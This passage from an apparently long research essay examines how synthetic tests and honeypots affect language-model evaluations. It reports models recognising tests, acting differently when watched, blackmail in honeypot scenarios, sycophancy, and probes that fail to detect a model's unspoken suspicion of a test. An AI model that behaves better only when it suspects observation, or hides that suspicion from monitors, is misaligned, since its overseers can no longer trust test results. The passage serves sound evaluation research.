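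Versions of the models that reason before answering were 9 to 31 points more suspicious than versions that don't. Their reasoning mentioned features such as "textbook comprehensiveness" and an unusually structured specification. Annotators had noticed similar features in simulated customers' messages. A model that reasons about a generator's ordinary habits may therefore take them as signs of a test. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because GPT-5 wrote both styles.

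The effect of authorship alone is still unmeasured. Measuring it would require a person and a language model, or two language models, to write the same requests in the same format. Nayan and colleagues varied the format, Baek and colleagues varied the style of a single author, and the tests used by Williams and colleagues differed from real conversations in almost every respect.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

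Even perfect recognition leaves the score unchanged if h₁ equals h₀. To estimate the difference between the two, Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represent being in a test and suppressed them while the model worked.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that suppressing these directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests much less and, in some cases, misbehave more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so suspicion of being tested accounted for only part of its improvement.

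The effect was weaker in Opus 4.5. Misbehaviour rose modestly in Anthropic's automated audit, but it also rose, by a smaller amount, when Anthropic suppressed randomly chosen directions. Two of the three honeypot tests showed no change, and blackmail increased slightly. In a sycophancy test, suppressing several of the directions made the model push back less firmly against simulated users with impossible beliefs. Suppressing random directions sometimes changed the score by as much, so Anthropic concluded that suspicion was unlikely to have a severe effect on this test. According to its system card, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than its predecessors, but Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

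Telling models that they are being tested has less clear effects. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. The average fell to 13.2% when the models were told in the prompt that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. Any reminder that the reply matters may make models more cautious.

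Suspicion could also make a model behave worse. Baek and colleagues propose that some models misbehave in tests out of sycophancy towards researchers, who seem to expect something interesting, and they call this performative misalignment. If they are right, h₁ − h₀ can be negative, in which case a test makes the model look worse than it is. Their evidence is indirect. For example, three of the four models they fine-tuned to be more sycophantic became significantly better at telling the researcher's style from the ordinary one. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out the usual explanation, which is deliberate deception.

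### Does training on generated honeypots make models more suspicious?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that training on honeypots might make a model more aware of evaluations. This might happen, for instance, if the same process generates the training honeypots and the tests but real situations look different. The model could learn to associate text from that process with being judged. Redwood Research makes the point in a single sentence and offers no data. Tim Hua, in *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), likewise advises developers not to train on synthetic honeypots if they also test with them.

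Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and the model mentioned tests far more often than its predecessors. The UK AI Security Institute counted such remarks in 16.6% of its scenarios for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing at a rate of 58% for Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for Opus 4.1. During training, similar remarks appeared mostly in exercises about high-stakes decisions by AI agents.

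Anthropic wrote that it expected the change to be connected with its broader safety training, which had come to cover behaviour like that in the tests. It did not train a copy of the model without the honeypots to check this. When the UK institute asked the model directly to tell tests from real use, the model did about as well as earlier models. The change therefore seems to be more in how often the model mentions tests than in its ability to recognise them.

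Opus 4.5 provides a rough comparison, because Anthropic left the honeypots out of its training. In the scenarios that Souly and colleagues used, an early version mentioned the possibility of a test 12.7% of the time without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. This is consistent with honeypots encouraging such remarks. But the early version was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising the sabotage scenarios when asked, so its lower rate doesn't mean that it noticed less.

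The difference then disappeared as training went on, because Opus 4.5 mentioned tests more and more until it did so about as often as Sonnet 4.5. A model can therefore come to mention tests often without honeypots in its training. Anthropic suspects that the cause was training that taught the model to think about the motives behind a user's request, including the possibility of a test. Hua suggests a broader habit of reasoning about what earns a reward, since recognising an alignment test tells the model how to act. Both explanations are conjectures. Hua also points out that Anthropic may have made other changes to reduce awareness besides removing the honeypots.

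Counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted is also becoming a worse measure of whether it recognises one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK institute's results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, it recognised 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned a test unprompted in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

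Researchers also cannot yet reliably tell from a model's activations when it suspects a test but doesn't say so. Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add the symbol § to its reply when it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried ten probes and two other kinds of method on its activations. None could consistently predict when the symbol would appear.

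All this evidence is about honeypots in general, not the kind in Redwood Research's conjecture, which share a source with the test. The evidence from Sonnet 4.5 doesn't settle the conjecture, because people apparently built most of Anthropic's own honeypot tests. The two-generator experiment proposed for honesty could test it by using honeypots as the training data and measuring how well models recognise tests. If the conjecture is right, each model should be better at recognising tests by the generator that wrote its training data.

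## How can a developer check whether a pass depends on the shared fingerprint?

A developer with a score of 96% on a same-generator test can learn a lot about that score without retraining anything. The developer needs the training items, the test items, a sample of natural prompts on the same subject and, for comparison, a copy of the model from before the honesty training. For the assistant that shouldn't flatter, the natural prompts would be messages in which real people share their work or plans, taken from consenting users or from a public collection such as WildChat.

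### Measuring the fingerprint

The easiest check is to train source classifiers on part of each set and test them on the rest. If the developer split the training and test items at random, a classifier should do no better than chance at telling them apart. If another classifier easily distinguishes both sets from natural prompts, they share a fingerprint that the model could have used as a shortcut, though this check can't show whether it did.

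A linear classifier based on word and phrase frequencies is useful to include because the developer can read its weights. If the heaviest weights are on "novel" and "restaurant", the sets differ in subject, and the developer should match the subjects before concluding that the sets differ in style.

The classifier's scores can also hint at how the model behaves. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) studied small models that search for restatements of a maths problem. They trained an n-gram classifier to tell language models' rewrites from human-written problems, then compared its scores with the search models' rankings. A model trained on text written with the test's own prompt tended to rank documents higher if they read like a language model's work (a correlation of 0.17), while a model trained on restatements from an algebra program did not.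 The invented developer could similarly check whether honesty rises as natural prompts come closer to the generator's style. A rise would be only a hint, since users who write in full sentences may also give the model more to assess.

### Rewriting the test items

A stronger check is to change the style of each test item while keeping its content. For example, the developer could rewrite the novelist's tidy paragraph as two hurried lines with the same facts. If the honesty score then falls from 96% to 70%, the generator's style seems to account for 26 points of the original score.

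A convincing rewrite is hard to produce, because fingerprints often survive paraphrase. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) studied simulated users of a search system. The simulated messages averaged 37.5 words and real ones 12.8, and a classifier separated the two with an AUROC of 0.88. The researchers tried asking for messages of about 12 words without pleasantries, searching automatically for better instructions, and giving the model real messages to imitate, but none of this brought the AUROC much below 0.85. Fine-tuning a small model on real messages lowered it to 0.45, about the level of guessing. Three human annotators each spotted the original simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in at most 11.

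An incomplete rewrite makes the effect of style look too small. When Zerhoudi and colleagues evaluated search with the original simulator, it overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. The version with short messages overestimated it by 0.087, and the fine-tuned version's error was 0.014, which could have been chance. So a developer who only shortened the messages would have removed little more than a third of the bias. However, the real messages came from the organisers of a research competition, and the bias appeared only on the harder of two collections.

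The hypothetical developer could fine-tune a rewriting model on real messages, or pay people to rewrite the items, and then run the source classifier again. If the classifier still recognises the rewritten items as generated, a small drop in honesty is only weak evidence that the pass doesn't depend on the fingerprint.

Rewriting can also change the content. If the short version of a business plan leaves out the fact that nobody has bought the product, the model has less to be honest about. One solution is to write both versions from the same record. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) is a medical benchmark that turns structured clinical data into patient notes. Kimi 2.5 wrote the notes, and a model related to GPT 5.3 rewrote those of 100 patients from the same data. The ranking of four models hardly changed, and Kimi showed no consistent advantage on the notes in its own style. But this check tested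 models' familiarity with their own style, and a model fine-tuned on thousands of Kimi's notes might have reacted differently.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) developed useful safeguards for this kind of editing in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their tool, CHIVE, looks for the cause of a model's odd behaviour by changing a prompt one detail at a time. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

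The researchers sampled 30 replies to each version because single replies vary. A language model that didn't know the result described each edit and flagged any that changed several things. Another agent then made the edit again from a description, to see whether the effect recurred. Each of the two filters removed about 10% of the cases. The hypothetical developer could add a control by rewording the test items in the generator's own style. If that alone lowers the score by ten points, the rewriting is probably damaging the items.

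### Rewriting natural prompts

The developer can also ask the generator to rewrite each natural prompt in its own way. If honesty rises from 45% to 80%, something in the generator's version makes the model more honest than it is with the messages people actually wrote. This rise is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop on rewritten test items, because the situations come from real use. The test is also easier to set up, since the generator doesn't have to imitate a person.

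The main risk is that the generator adds information. It might turn a cover letter with the word "thoughts?" into a message from someone applying for a first management job who would value an honest assessment. The model may then be more honest because the user asked for honesty. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, the judge rated real messages as more typical of users than a model's reconstructions on every dimension, so such rewriting changes more than vocabulary. The developer can list the facts and requests in both versions and discard pairs that don't match. If this removes too many pairs, mostly long and complete messages will remain, and those already resemble the generator's.

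Testing the model on a second generator's versions of the same prompts would show how specific the cue is to the first generator. If honesty rises to 80% with those too, the model is responding to something common to AI-written text, or to clear writing. Testing equally clear and complete versions written by a person would help separate these explanations.

### Reading the four scores

The invented results fit into a two-by-two table:

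| Source of the content | Generator's style | Natural style |
|---|---|---|
| Generated test items | 96% | 70% |
| Natural prompts | 80% | 45% |

Across the rows, the generator's style adds 26 points to the generated items and 35 to the natural prompts. Down the columns, generated content adds 16 points in the generator's style and 25 in natural style. The 51-point gap between the test and natural prompts therefore splits into 26 for style and 25 for content, or 35 and 16, depending on which change comes first. Averaging the two orders gives about 30 points for style and 20 for content.

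The 20 points for content may partly reflect the fingerprint, which also includes the topics and situations the generator produces most often. The generator may produce plans with obvious flaws because they make good examples, and the model may have learned to be honest about those. Alternatively, real requests may just be harder.

The difference between the two style effects, 35 and 26, means little because one score, 96%, is close to the maximum, which compresses differences. In log-odds, the scale of the earlier toy model, the order is reversed: the style effect is 1.6 for natural prompts and 2.3 for generated items.

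Some of the 35-point difference could also be due to chance. Suppose the 45% and 80% come from 200 natural prompts, and that rewriting them changed 80 replies from flattering to honest and 10 from honest to flattering. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then about 8 points either way. Comparing two versions of each prompt gives a more precise result than comparing two unrelated sets of 200.

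Running the same four tests on the model from before the honesty training shows how much of each effect the training caused. If that model was honest on 40% of the natural prompts as written and 55% in the generator's style, then 15 points of the 35-point effect of style existed before training, possibly because the generator's versions are easier to answer honestly or look more like a test. Training would then have added the other 20 points, and raised honesty on natural prompts as written by only 5 points.

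In *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, models from the same families as its generators scored 5.88 points higher than other models. They were probably just better models, because their lead was no larger on the tasks that a model had written than on the others. Without this extra comparison, the lead could be mistaken for a benefit from shared authorship.

### Using items by another author

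Rewriting the items doesn't change which situations they cover, so the developer also needs items that someone else devised. Using a new generator with the old instructions isn't enough, as the maths experiment by Habibullah and colleagues shows.

In one experiment, two copies of a search model were trained on 6,145 examples each. Qwen3-32B wrote one copy's examples using the benchmark's published prompt, and a computer algebra program produced the other's. Gemini 3 Flash had written the benchmark, so neither copy had trained on output from the test's generator. The copy trained on Qwen3-32B's examples still found the right document for 62% of the easy questions, compared with 17% for the other copy.

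The researchers then used olympiad problems that different countries printed in different languages. The first copy's lead shrank from 45 points to about 10, and both copies did worse than the original model, which scored 85%. The training data was all in English, so part of the drop may come from forgetting other languages. On reprints in the same language, neither copy had a clear lead.

A copy trained partly on restatements that a language model wrote from an unrelated prompt recovered 30 of the 45 points. A copy trained partly on restatements made by machine translation into another language and back recovered fewer than two. So much of the advantage came from training on language models' writing in general, and most of the rest came from the shared prompt. The experiment tested a search skill in a small model, so the proportions may not hold for honesty. But a developer who changes the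 generator should also have someone else write the prompt.

Training on data built like a test can produce a real gain. The researchers also trained a model on data built like MELD, another maths benchmark, which raised the model's score by 27 points. The model improved on the problems printed in two languages too, so it had learned something useful.

Scores on the new and old items aren't directly comparable if one set is harder than the other. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with images and tools, gave GPT-5.4 the same 258 scenario outlines that Gemini 3.1 Pro had used. GPT-5.4 failed to produce valid data for 80 of them, and a quality check rejected another 78. The ranking of agents was similar on the remaining 100 (a correlation of 0.80), but these may be the outlines that were easiest to turn into scenarios. As a precaution, developers can compare the structure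 of the two sets. For *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote new questions from the same source texts that Qwen-Plus had used. Among the multiple-answer questions, 56 of Claude's and 54 of Qwen's had three correct statements, so this feature probably didn't make one set harder.

Each generator should also write tests for every topic. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested emotional support on seven topics, such as grief and loneliness. It used two generators as a robustness check, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for four topics and GPT-5.4 wrote those for the other three. If a model does worse on GPT-5.4's topics, the cause may be GPT-5.4's writing or the topics themselves. Having both generators write scenarios for all seven topics would have separated these two causes.

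Huang and colleagues also had four judges score 74 real conversations between people, and the judges agreed well with one another. This tested the judges but not the models under study, which never replied to those people. So it doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that their findings are not a quirk of generated conversations.

A small change in score between generators is also hard to interpret without a full comparison. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a classifier trained on GPT-written text had an F1 of 0.277 on new text from the same generator and 0.233 to 0.376 on text from four others. The paper concludes that the classifier learned no single generator's fingerprint. But the other texts may have been easier, which would hide a loss from switching generators. The two-generator experiment proposed earlier would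 control for differences in difficulty. All five generators were also language models, so features common to AI text could have helped on every test.

With complex tests, the developer has to trace who wrote each part. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's data to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The training prompts were mostly real WildChat conversations. The models improved on new WildChat prompts and also on transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had played the user. So the improvement didn't depend on the source of the conversations. But both tests presented the edits in the same fixed template, with descriptions written by Claude. Two other results make it less likely that the template and descriptions explain the gain. The larger model improved even though Qwen had run the experiments behind its training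 data and Claude had run those behind the test. Both models also improved on an older test with a different kind of question.

### Comparing generated items with real ones

The best comparison uses the same test for generated and human-written items. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) does this by giving simulated users the same tasks that real users had in about 1,000 conversations from 16 domains. It warns that simulated users may make a chatbot look better than it is.

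*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measures how well a program can detect false references in scientific papers. GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the false references made by altering a real one, 89% of those found in real papers, and 66% of those written by language models. GPT-5.1 had written most of the last group itself, so it showed no sign of being better at catching its own false references, although that group could have hidden such an advantage if its references were harder to detect.

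Altered and real items had similar rates but differed in content. Among the real false references for which the researchers released details, 79% had more than one wrong field, compared with 13% of the altered ones. Tests on title length, number of authors and year found no significant difference for six of nine error types, but each type had only about 5 to 20 real examples. Kim and colleagues rightly say that the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the two kinds are equivalent.

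Researchers who built a benchmark for detecting false references added 341 references from another study, because their own generation process might have left fingerprints. ChatGPT had produced these references, and the other study's researchers had checked them by hand. GPT-5.1's detection rate was almost the same as on the main benchmark (85% and 84%), but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to 29%. Testing only GPT-5.1 would have suggested that the benchmark's results carried over to the new set. The mix of errors also differed, with complete inventions making up 139 of the 169 false references in the new set, so the drop can't be attributed to the different generation process alone.

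### How far natural prompts can be trusted

Public conversations can be informative even if they are old or unrepresentative. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They used the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in these replies to predict the rates in OpenAI's own traffic. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of about 3 on average.

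The six categories most relevant to AI agents, such as lying about tools, had errors about 37 times larger than the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and few involved tools. A developer can therefore use such data to check for flattery in ordinary chats, but not to check how an assistant behaves when it runs a company's email.

Sheahan and Carroll also found that 11 models ranked almost identically on WildChat and Petri, with a correlation of 0.97. They suggest this may be because WildChat picks up a broad tendency that also affects high-stakes behaviour, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults. In either case, similar rankings don't imply similar scores. The invented assistant could rank first on both kinds of test and still score 96% on one and 45% on the other.

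Natural conversations can also carry a generator's fingerprint, because they contain an assistant's earlier replies. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models to judge how much transcripts from real use looked like tests. The model that wrote the transcript explained 11% of the variation in their ratings, and every judge rated Claude's transcripts the least test-like. A developer who compares one-message test items with long natural conversations should therefore also report results for opening messages alone.

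Rare situations are harder to check because finding examples takes many conversations. If a situation occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer needs about 3/p conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. For a situation that arises once in 500 chats, such as a user mentioning a ruinous plan in passing, that is about 1,500 conversations. Finding 100 examples would take around 50,000. The 100,000 WildChat conversations could include an example of a situation with a frequency of about 0.003%, but a single example is almost no evidence of how a model usually behaves.

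Situations that tempt a model to commit sabotage or blackmail are too rare to sample, so developers can have people write some of the test scenarios and apply the rewriting checks to the rest. If the generator's style has little effect in common situations, developers have some reason to trust generated tests of rare ones, but only by analogy.

### Diversity filters and mixed generators

Developers often respond to these problems by making generated data more varied. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 to write over 410,000 scenarios about conflicting values, because each model had its own style and tended towards different topics. The researchers also selected 300,000 scenarios in which even the most similar pairs drew different behaviour from models. This shows that the scenarios vary, but not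 how close they are to real users' messages, and a varied set can be as easy to recognise as a repetitive one.

The maths experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether such measures work. Regenerating the benchmark's correct documents with its own instructions removed less than a quarter of the gap, and using several prompts removed less than two fifths. Most of the gap remained in both cases, which fits the earlier finding that training on four generators' text widened a model's range much less than training on human answers did.

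Mixing generators may work better if each one writes every kind of training conversation, so that no generator's style predicts an honest reply. Even then, any features the generators share will remain in the data.

More realistic user messages seem to be a better remedy. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared assistants trained with different simulated users. The assistants trained with more realistic simulated users did better on 1,024 real conversations kept out of the training data. They mainly improved in how they dealt with the user, while their ability to solve problems changed little. Flattery is also part of how an assistant deals with people, so more realistic simulated users might help honesty training too, though the study did not test this.

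Adding natural prompts with honest replies to the training data addresses the cause more directly. The developer needs to keep a separate set of natural prompts for testing, preferably written by different people, so that the test and the training data don't share authors as they do in the crowdsourced datasets. Habibullah and colleagues similarly advise test builders to include a portion made without any generator and to report scores on it separately. They also recommend publishing how much a model gains from training on data built like the test, so that readers can judge how much of a high score might come from that resemblance.
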